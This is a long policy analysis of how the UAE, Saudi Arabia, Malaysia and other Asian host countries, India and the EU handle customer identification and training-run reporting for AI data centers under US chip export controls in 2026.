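| Microsoft-G42 agreement | Standards for export controls and data protection | None, though it has standards for responsible AI |
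| Common Operating Picture | Continuous checks that users are authorised | Tracks workloads, with no stated duty to report large runs |

### The July 2026 rule

BIS raised the UAE's standing in the export-control system on 10 July 2026 and published the rule in the Federal Register on 14 July. BIS sorts countries into groups, which affect what companies can send to them without a licence. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moves the UAE out of Groups D:3 and D:4, which carry restrictions related to chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and into Group A:5, alongside close American allies such as Japan and Germany.

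The move makes it easier to send approved recipients military goods, satellites and some industrial equipment. For advanced AI chips, BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted three sets of recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

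Other companies can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, including how well the company can comply and whether it has complied before. MGX, a state-backed investment firm, is not on the list, but BIS says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the firm.

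The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users of the chips are on the list. Suppose a server maker sells 10,000 chips through a distributor in Dubai to Core42, which will run them itself. The server maker needs no licence, because a distributor does not have to be listed. If Core42 instead installs the servers for a state-owned oil company to operate, the oil company is an unlisted end user and the server maker needs a licence.

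The rule is less clear about cases where the oil company rents the chips from Core42 over the internet, because it does not discuss cloud customers. If each cloud customer counted as an end user, Amazon would need BIS's approval for every client in the UAE, which would make its exemption almost useless. BIS therefore probably uses "end user" to mean the organisations that hold or operate the hardware. On that reading, BIS vets the operators and leaves them to vet their customers. The rule does not prescribe a procedure for checking customers or require reports on training runs.

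An exemption also removes the licence, where BIS would normally set such conditions. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods the rule covers, which it estimates will save $950. With each application that is no longer filed, BIS loses a chance to ask a data center who its customers are.

BIS has kept one such occasion for G42 and Core42, whose approval lasts 270 days. According to the legal analysis on Mondaq, they must by then become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define a US company, so it is unclear whether a new headquarters would be enough or whether Emirati investors would have to sell shares. Under a note to the list, the approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. Even if G42 moved to Delaware, it might therefore need BIS to act, and BIS could first ask for proof that its customer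 checks work.

### The UAE under the November 2026 rule

According to Holland & Knight, the November rule contains a separate licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved entities. This seems to give the July arrangement a stronger legal basis. Mondaq had pointed out that the binding text of the July rule exempted only a less powerful class of advanced chips. For the most powerful class, BIS only explained in the rule's introduction when it would enforce the worldwide licence requirement, which came from the now-rescinded Diffusion Rule.

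American companies outside the list of eight face stricter rules in the UAE than in Malaysia. A cloud start-up, for example, would need a licence in Abu Dhabi but could use the exception for American-owned recipients in Johor. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, the same exception might also let it receive chips in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three listed countries.

Approval does not exempt companies from the worldwide control on data centers. Under the July Federal Register text, a listed company must still comply with the end-use controls in part 744 of the export regulations, and BIS added the data-center control to that part four months later. Core42 and its suppliers therefore have the same duties regarding Chinese-owned customers as companies anywhere else. The best-defined customer check in the UAE comes from that worldwide control, and the May 2025 promise adds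 little to it in writing.

If BIS decides that the UAE tolerates evasion, the country could lose its new status and return to its old country group, and its companies could lose their exemptions.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's status, and neither does any other state in the Middle East, including Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, where the UAE was until July. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the November rule restores the older licence requirement for that group. It describes the exception for American-owned recipients only in connection with Malaysia and the other four newly listed countries, so an American cloud company would probably need a licence to bring advanced chips to Riyadh.

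The main Saudi buyer is Humain, a state-backed AI company that the kingdom launched in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. At 54,000 TPP per chip, each allotment comes to 1.89 billion TPP, or about 119,000 H100s. Humain alone could therefore buy more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Saudi Arabia by ordinary licence through 2027, even with government assurances.

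The department did not specify the requirements when it announced the sales. Its wording could mean a duty to report where the chips are or a duty to name every customer. Location reports would help against smuggling but would give BIS no information about remote users. The announcement did not mention reports on training runs.

BIS can write detailed customer checks into a licence, as its January 2026 policy on chips for China shows. Humain may therefore have stricter written duties than G42 has for chips it receives under its exemption, although the UAE has the better status. G42's licence conditions probably still apply to chips it received under licence. The worldwide data-center control also applies to both companies.

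### What pulls the Gulf states each way

The UAE has already benefited considerably from aligning itself with Washington. The UAE Embassy reports that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, and quotes Al Otaiba as saying that his country is "not hedging". The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led economic security initiative, and committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI projects with investments in American ones.

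Customer checks cost little beside such sums, and an operator loses more from the business it has to refuse. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for a year pays about $438 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used in 2023. An operator with a queue of other customers loses little by turning that one away. If the Gulf builds more capacity than American companies and their clients want, refusing a Chinese customer will cost the operator much more.

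The region also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with China. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, told The National that the UAE had reserved its highest-level technology partnerships for American companies. But he saw continuing Chinese interest in the region's technology sector and thought many Chinese companies had compelling offers. An Emirati operator could buy Chinese telecoms equipment or sell services to a Chinese trading company without renting it advanced chips, so customer checks need not end the relationship. They might strain it, though, because a data center would have to check every customer for Chinese shareholders and pass the results to an American exporter.

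The checks also raise a sovereignty concern. If an Emirati hospital group or ministry uses G42's machines, live American monitoring of the cluster could reveal who is using it and how heavily. The UAE may accept this in return for the campus. Saudi Arabia would have more reason to hesitate if Washington asked for the same access while still requiring a licence for its chips, although it could also offer the access to win better treatment.

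### Whether a general law would help them

A deal with G42 or Humain does not cover other operators. A general law could require every compute provider in the country to check its customers, and developers, including state-backed ones, to report their largest training runs.

The UAE would benefit somewhat from a customer identification law, because its own regulator would hold customer records that currently go to exporters or American officials. An Emirati company applying to join BIS's list could also cite a good inspection report as evidence of its "compliance capabilities". Saudi Arabia could gain more, because its companies have no exemptions and have to persuade BIS through licence applications. The benefit is uncertain for both countries, since the published American rules do not promise a country easier access for passing such a law.

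The case for a reporting law is weaker if the aim is to please Washington, because the published deals do not require training-run reports. A government would have to want the information for its own purposes, such as preparing for a dangerous model or knowing what foreign companies are doing on its territory. Emirati and Saudi officials can probably learn a lot about G42 and Humain by asking. They have less influence over OpenAI or xAI, so a reporting law would help them most with those companies. The companies might object to telling a foreign government about unreleased models, and could ask the White House to intervene.

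Local developers might object too, since a reporting duty would apply to projects the state is funding. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep the burden small at first, as few developers are likely to reach it. But exempting state-backed developers would make the law ineffective as a safety measure, because the state backs the companies with the most chips. The regulator would also need enough independence to question a company whose chairman might be more powerful than the regulator.

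### Whether anyone can enforce the promises

The arrangement had American sceptics from the start. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and seven colleagues wrote to Lutnick and the secretary of state in May 2025. They wanted protections for human rights and safeguards against the technology ending up in Russia or China, The National reports. Customer checks might help keep the technology out of Russia and China, but they do little to protect human rights. An Emirati security agency has no Chinese parent company, so it would pass an ownership check whatever it planned to do with the chips.

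David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily prevent diversion. He pointed out that AI hardware is far too large to smuggle in a briefcase like diamonds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at about the same time that there was "little evidence" of smuggling to China, a claim that looks weaker after the Super Micro indictment. But remote customers don't need to move the hardware. A front company could use servers in Abu Dhabi on behalf of a developer in Shenzhen, and an inspector would still find every server in place.

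Lutnick gave a better answer when he promised that Washington would authorise data centers only if they worked with approved operators and cloud providers, naming six American companies as examples. These companies have staff, assets and other government business in the United States, so American officials can punish them. The argument applies less well to G42 and Core42, which BIS approved in their own right in July 2026, and hardly at all to Emirati government agencies.

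Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule and called on Lutnick to testify about its security risks. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. The payment makes it harder to trust that officials would refuse MGX a licence if its customer checks were poor, though it does not prove that BIS favoured the company in return.

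Foreign policy could also make Washington reluctant to punish the UAE. BIS justified the July upgrade partly by the country's role in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the UAE as increasingly important to American strategy toward Iran. An administration that needs Emirati help in a war will not readily downgrade the country because one data center failed to identify a customer's Chinese shareholder.

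The Emirati government answers by citing its record. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, Al Otaiba (2026) called the UAE a steadfast ally through six American administrations, and the embassy points to the country's nuclear energy programme, which operates under strict safeguards. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country and says it works closely with Emirati authorities. This is fair evidence that the two governments can protect sensitive equipment together. But nuclear inspectors look for material that someone has moved or misused, and a customer who hides behind a front company leaves no such physical evidence.

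The United States' strongest leverage over the UAE is probably its control over future chip deliveries. The first 500 megawatts are only a tenth of the planned campus, and the operators will later have to replace ageing chips. BIS can let G42's approval lapse or delay a shipment without downgrading the whole country. These measures work only if American officials find out about a bad customer, which depends on records that G42 and the cloud companies keep themselves.

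## Malaysia and other Asian host countries: disclosure laws of their own

Malaysian companies have no exemption like G42's, and their government plans its own disclosure law for data centers. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. This is the closest any South-East Asian country has come to a parallel disclosure requirement of its own. But the government is still drafting the law, and on 1 December Johari told Parliament that his officials did not know who was importing the chips.

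South-East Asia matters a great deal for export control. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October 2026 that the region would have about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing by the end of the year, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). Malaysia also has a lot of money at stake. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that data centers accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

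### A permit for chips that leave the country

In early 2025, U.S. requests to Malaysia focused mainly on smuggling. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, said in March that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and make sure that servers reached their intended data centers, Malay Mail reported. Singapore had recently charged three men in a $390 million fraud case over servers that may have gone through Malaysia to China. Investigators had found no evidence that the chips ever arrived at the Malaysian data center named as their destination. Tengku Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister, but warned that enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not".

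Malaysian police have been investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025 under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's export-control law. They are looking into proxy companies, illegal purchases and the possible use of Malaysia as a transit hub. The home minister would not say whether they had found evidence to support the allegations, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

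In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The Straits Times dates the requirement to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), which carries the same report from the Malaysian newspaper The Star, puts it in "July last year". HeadTopics' *Malaysia Investigating Nvidia Chip Diversion Allegations Since April 2025* also gives July 2025, and adds that importing the chips requires no permit.

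The permit therefore helps only against smuggling. A company could bring 10,000 H100s into the state of Johor, rent them all to a developer in Shenzhen and still comply fully, as long as the chips stayed there. Because importers don't apply for anything, the ministry also gets no list of who has the chips from the permit system.

### The Megaspeed case

The allegations against Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, involve both smuggling and remote access. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centers. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix bought at least $4.8 billion of hardware containing Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Dakwaan M'sia pintas sekatan cip Nvidia ke China* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to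 Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China and says it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance. If the chips stayed in Johor and Alibaba used them over the internet, Speedmatrix would not have needed a Malaysian permit. American law was unclear, since BIS did not claim until November 2026 that its older rules already covered some rentals. If chips left Malaysia without a permit after July 2025, Speedmatrix or whoever shipped them may have broken Malaysian law.

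In December 2025 Megaspeed said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026). The ministry replied in November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits to data centers were routine monitoring.

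The government's position on Speedmatrix changed within about a week. On 10 November, Johari said he had received no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. Two days later he said there were no plans to investigate, and that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating the company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

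On 23 November, the United States added seven firms to the Entity List, including Speedmatrix and a second Malaysian company, MSFusion. Tan reports that Malaysia's investment agency will advise every data-center operator not to host those firms, lease them space or provide services to them. Operators can easily recognise Speedmatrix as a tenant, but they will find it much harder to spot any of the seven firms renting through somebody else.

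### What operators would disclose

Johari's plan of 12 November would have operators tell the government how many GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where each site is, and who the operators and their largest cloud customers are. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that the government wants to monitor data centers while they operate, not only when it approves them. The government had approved 117 projects by then, and 55 were operating.

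Operators would have to declare only GPUs that are subject to American export controls. This limits their burden, but BIS would then decide what a Malaysian law covers. If BIS stopped controlling the H200, Malaysian operators might no longer have to declare it, even though the chip would be just as useful for training a large model.

Press reports differ on how much operators would have to disclose about their customers. Tom's Hardware mentions "hyperscale customers", but Johari told The Star that his ministry would collect information about Chinese customers "on an ongoing basis" under the new requirements. If operators have to identify only the hyperscalers, Malaysia will learn that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon occupies a site, but not who rents computing capacity from that company.

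| Malaysian measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for AI chips of American origin | In force since July 2025 | Chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it |
| Advice on the seven listed firms | Announced; advice only | Hosting, leasing and services |
| Disclosure by data centers | Announced on 12 November 2026; not yet law | Imports of controlled GPUs, electricity, location, operators and some customers |
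| Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill | In drafting; the Digital Ministry expects to table it in 2027 | Data-center regulation, probably including the disclosure duty |

The ministry says it is already gathering customer information, but until Parliament passes a law it may have to rely on operators to cooperate voluntarily. The cabinet still has to approve the bill's text, and tabling the bill only starts its passage through Parliament. Data centers that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get an American licence, so they will have to comply with American rules long before Malaysian ones.

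None of the reports mentions a duty for operators to disclose what their customers are training. The GPU figures would still help somewhat with safety oversight, because they would show which sites could handle a very large run. A regulator watching for a 10²⁶ FLOP run could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of advanced chips. It would then have to ask those operators what their customers were doing, and the announced plan gives it no clear power to do so.

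### Why the ministry does not know the customers

When The Star asked in November, the trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation operators in particular may not know who ultimately uses the computing power. When a company like Speedmatrix rents a hall, only that tenant has the list of companies that log in to the servers.

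A law could overcome the confidentiality clauses fairly easily, because such clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. An operator that wants to cooperate would then be free to name its tenants. But operators can't disclose names they never had, so Malaysia would have to put the duty on tenants and resellers as well, or require operators to write it into their leases. The government has not said whether it will do either.

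The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips so that officials could name them in a public registry and check whether the equipment later went elsewhere.

His statement is a little surprising, because some of this information evidently exists. The New York Times used trade records to count more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix in the year to June 2025. Companies must have some of it too. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business. To keep to that limit, a partner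 has to know which customers are Chinese. The Malaysian government's difficulty may mainly be that nobody is required to give it the records.

An American list would help with the registry, but it would include only buyers, not remote users. It might also be incomplete, because most of the chips already in Malaysia arrived before BIS required the licence applications that will give it the names of future buyers.

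Johari also seems to expect American officials to do more than their rule requires of them. On 18 November he said that customers from outside the United States might need more extensive know-your-customer checks "by US authorities", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Under the November rule, the data center does the checking and the exporter reviews it. An operator that waits for US officials to vet its tenants could find that its supplier won't ship. Johari did say that Malaysia had not yet received anything official and knew only what it had read in the media. He also told operators that they should not operate in Malaysia if they were not prepared to comply with American rules.

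### Why electricity use cannot count chips

Regulators have good reason to track electricity use, because a data center can't hide it from the power company. If an operator declares 20,000 imported GPUs but uses little electricity for a year, inspectors should visit. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for all the capacity they reserve. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for 100, which would make it more expensive to keep an empty data center as a front for smuggling.

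It is difficult to estimate the number of chips at a site from an electricity meter reading. Tom's Hardware notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its rated power, and processors, memory, networking and cooling also use power in amounts that vary from site to site.

A Malaysian data center in the Megaspeed story shows how large the error can be. Bloomberg reported that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, once meant for Megaspeed, to another cloud company. If the chips use half of that and draw their full rated power, the capacity could supply about 49,000 H100s or 34,000 B200s. The B200s would have roughly 60 percent more total processing performance on the same electricity. Removing 758 H100s, enough to exceed the American threshold, would reduce the site's consumption by about 1.5 percent, which an ordinary change in workload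 could easily hide.

An electricity meter cannot detect remote access, because a chip uses the same power whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. To count the hardware, Malaysia would need chip models, serial numbers and inspections. Johari has not said whether the law will require them.

### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand responded to the November rule by opening talks with Washington, and none has announced a law that would make compute providers identify their customers. According to The Thaiger, the Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had stopped its partners from delivering AI servers to the three countries and Malaysia while it worked out how to comply.

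Singapore's ministries said on 17 November that the country wants legitimate companies to have "trusted access" to chips. They added that they "do not condone" companies using their association with Singapore to violate other countries' export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Singapore does not enforce American export law, so it pursues false statements instead. The three men charged in 2025 face fraud charges, and its investigation of Megaspeed, which began in February 2025, concerns suspected false declarations about servers.

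This could support customer checks without any new statute. If a buyer in Singapore lies to a supplier about where servers are going or who will use them, it risks prosecution there whatever BIS does. But this method depends on information from the supplier. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said the authorities had received very little information from the American server maker Supermicro, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* reports that the home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. Host countries can reasonably point to this when Washington asks them for records.

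Indonesia's communications and digital minister, Meutya Hafid, first defended the country, saying it was nonaligned and used the chips in line with international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). Ten days later she announced three measures: a common position across the government, stronger enforcement against misuse of digital infrastructure, and dialogue with Washington. As part of the second, she urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, principles that Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) calls "Know Your Customer" and "Know Your Customer's Workload".

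The workload principle is unusual because it at least touches on what the customer is doing, while most governments' measures so far concern who the customer is. An Indonesian operator that followed it seriously would know that a client was training a large model, although the minister did not ask operators to tell the government. The principle is also not binding. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026), in the newspaper JawaPos, describes the principles as an obligation, but the minister's own word in the article is "mendorong", to encourage.

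In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, says Indonesia's government should study its chip import records to find out which sectors use AI chips and which data centers run them.

Thailand has concentrated on re-exports. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country would scrutinise data centers that import high-end chips and act against any that send them on. The cabinet had approved a new framework for data centers in early November, but it sorts them into seven classes by electricity use, and no reported provision covers their customers. According to UDN's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局 泰國資料中心協會*, an official of the Thai data-center association sees an advantage in the timing. The official's reasoning is that the government has only begun to allocate electricity, so operators that have not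 yet signed contracts with Chinese customers can still look for others.

Thuntee Sukchotrat, a Thai technology executive, thinks checks on exports will not be enough. He says in UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國專家* that a user may log in through a valid account and still receive a service that needs a licence. Thailand would need to verify customers' identity, ownership and control, and establish who benefits from the computing power. He expects the authorities to find it hard to do this while protecting personal data and business secrets.

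### India's customer records

India has had a binding version of the identification duty since 2022, though for a different purpose. On 28 April of that year, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that responds to cyberattacks, issued directions under the Information Technology Act. The directions apply to data centers, cloud companies, firms that rent out virtual servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide a user's location by routing traffic through another computer.

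These providers must record each customer's validated name, address and phone number, "ownership pattern", purpose in hiring the service and dates of hire. They must also record the IP addresses the customer uses and the email and IP address given at registration. They have to keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. CERT-In can demand information when responding to an incident. If a provider refuses, it may be fined, or those responsible may be imprisoned for up to a year.

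On paper, the directions go further than the American proposal of 2024, which would not have required customers to state their purpose and would have required records to be kept for only two years. They also cover domestic customers and rentals of any size. But a customer can state its purpose in a single line, and the directions don't specify how far up a chain of companies the ownership record must go. They also don't mention AI chips or training. The records would help an investigator trace a hacked server, but a safety regulator would have to request them from each provider and might find the purpose given only as "machine learning".

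VPN companies reacted most strongly, because they sell privacy and many promise to keep no logs. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in 2022. Some continued to offer Indian IP addresses from machines in other countries, so Indian customers could still use the services without the records India required. Technology trade groups objected to the cost and the security risk of storing so much personal data. CERT-In gave providers until 25 September 2022 to set up customer validation, about three months longer than first planned, and exempted VPNs that companies run for their own staff.

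AI data centers would be slower to leave. A VPN company can rent a few servers in Singapore and close its Indian ones within days, but the owner of 10,000 GPUs would have to move them and find a new building and power contract. Customers could leave more easily, because a developer could rent GPUs in a neighbouring country that required less disclosure without moving any hardware.

The large cloud companies stayed in India, but there are no well-known public figures on how many providers validate their customers or how often CERT-In checks. India is therefore good evidence that a host country can impose the duty by a short administrative order, but it provides very little evidence about whether the records are accurate. Still, an Indian operator that follows the directions can show an American exporter the names and ownership details that the law required it to collect. A Malaysian operator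 has to ask its tenants for the same details even though no Malaysian law requires it to collect them.

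## The European Union and the United Kingdom: why neither has copied the American model

Unlike the Asian host countries, the European Union has a binding rule on very large training runs, but it applies to the company that develops the model. A cloud company that rents out the chips doesn't have to report the run or identify its customer. The United Kingdom has no such rule for developers or cloud companies, and its government tests advanced models by agreement with their developers.

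There is no clear sign that either the European Union or the United Kingdom has studied and rejected customer checks for compute providers. Their published objections to American policy are about chips, models and chip-making machines.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, includes rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If the training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the Act presumes the model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", which roughly means it could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security.

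That threshold is a tenth of the one Heim and Egan adopted in 2023. On their assumptions, renting enough chips to reach it in 60 days would cost about $35 million.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer, which the Act calls the model's "provider", has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The 2024 American proposal had almost the same deadline, 15 days, but applied it to the cloud company. The EU notification includes the developer's estimate of the computing power and how it made the estimate, according to PPC Land. The Act's reason for expecting early notice, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers plan large training runs well ahead and reserve the chips before they start.

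A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can designate a model that a developer failed to report, and it must publish a list of the models it classes as systemic risks.

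The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware against theft. It must also keep technical records, including of the computing resources and energy used in training, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request.

A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, a customer could run 1,500 H100s for 60 days and stay just below that limit, while using about twice as many chips as BIS's threshold for Chinese customers.

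The drug company in the earlier example would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the EU's threshold. The notification duty might still not apply, because a model that only designs molecules may not be general-purpose. In that case, the Commission could not designate the model either, since its power to designate covers only general-purpose models.

The AI Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Paris has to notify the Commission, even if it used no European data center. The Act does much more for safety oversight than for export control. It does not stop a developer in Shenzhen that has notified the Commission of its model and complied with every safety duty from continuing to rent European chips.

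### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to correct problems. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

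The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation.

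In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about that year's safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, and gave computing power as an example.

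### What cloud companies do not have to do

The EU's AI Act does not cover companies that only rent out chips, although their bills would be an obvious thing to compare with a developer's claim. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the Act's list of who it covers, which consists of developers, organisations that use AI systems, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and a few others. Microsoft and Google have duties for the models they develop themselves, but not for a model that a customer trains on their machines.

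Suppose a developer rents 6,000 H100s in Sweden for 60 days to train a model and doesn't notify the AI Office. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, the training used about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer broke the law. If they ran at 30 percent, it used about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no notification was required. The rental bill wouldn't show which speed was correct, but it would give the AI Office a reason to ask, and no one is required to send the office that bill.

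The EU's proposed cloud law has a different purpose from the American rules. The *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years and make governments less dependent on foreign cloud companies. It would sort cloud services into levels of sovereignty (four, according to Euronews, 2026), and member states would assess which level each public service needs.

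Under this proposal, public customers would check the cloud company, the reverse of the American model, in which the company checks its customers. The Commission's summary of the main measures mentions no duty to identify customers or report training runs. The detailed provisions could still contain such a duty, but the Commission would have had little reason to leave something so significant out of the summary. The European Parliament and the member states could also add one before they agree on a final text.

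EU cybersecurity law doesn't fill the gap either. The NIS2 directive requires cloud companies and data centers to manage risks to their own systems, and the Commission describes it as fully focused on technical cybersecurity. A proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would address risks from hardware and software suppliers. A certification scheme for cloud services, long in development and still unfinished in June 2026, concerns how secure the services are.

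NIS2 requires companies that register internet domain names to collect and verify each customer's name, email address and telephone number. A European customer check for large rentals of AI chips could therefore build on an existing principle. The ownership checks would be new, because a domain registrar doesn't have to find out who owns 25 percent of a customer.

### Why the EU might hold back

The Commission worries a great deal about dependence on foreign cloud companies. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70 percent of the market. In its cloud proposal, the Commission warns that foreign laws can force such companies to hand over data. The EU is trying to reduce American access to European data, so it has good reason to dislike the 2024 American proposal,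 which would have sent some European resellers' customer records to Washington.

Digital sovereignty is a much weaker reason to reject a European version. If cloud companies sent their reports to the AI Office, the EU would learn more about American companies' customers, about whom it now knows little. The desire for more data centers may matter more, since the EU might not want to burden an industry it is trying to triple in size. The burden could be small, though, if the duty covered only rentals large enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

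Export controls are harder to organise in the EU than in the United States. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the Commission updates the common list of controlled goods, while national authorities decide on licences. The Commission can add items only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted, and the Parliament and the Council each have at least two months to object. In the United States, BIS could put its November rule into force three days after releasing it.

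The member states can still agree on chip controls. In April 2026 they accepted new commitments, and on 20 November, the day after BIS's rule took effect, the EU widened its own controls. It already required export licences for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, such as the H100. The new entries cover data-center chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 would therefore need a licence if that area were 810 square millimetres or less.

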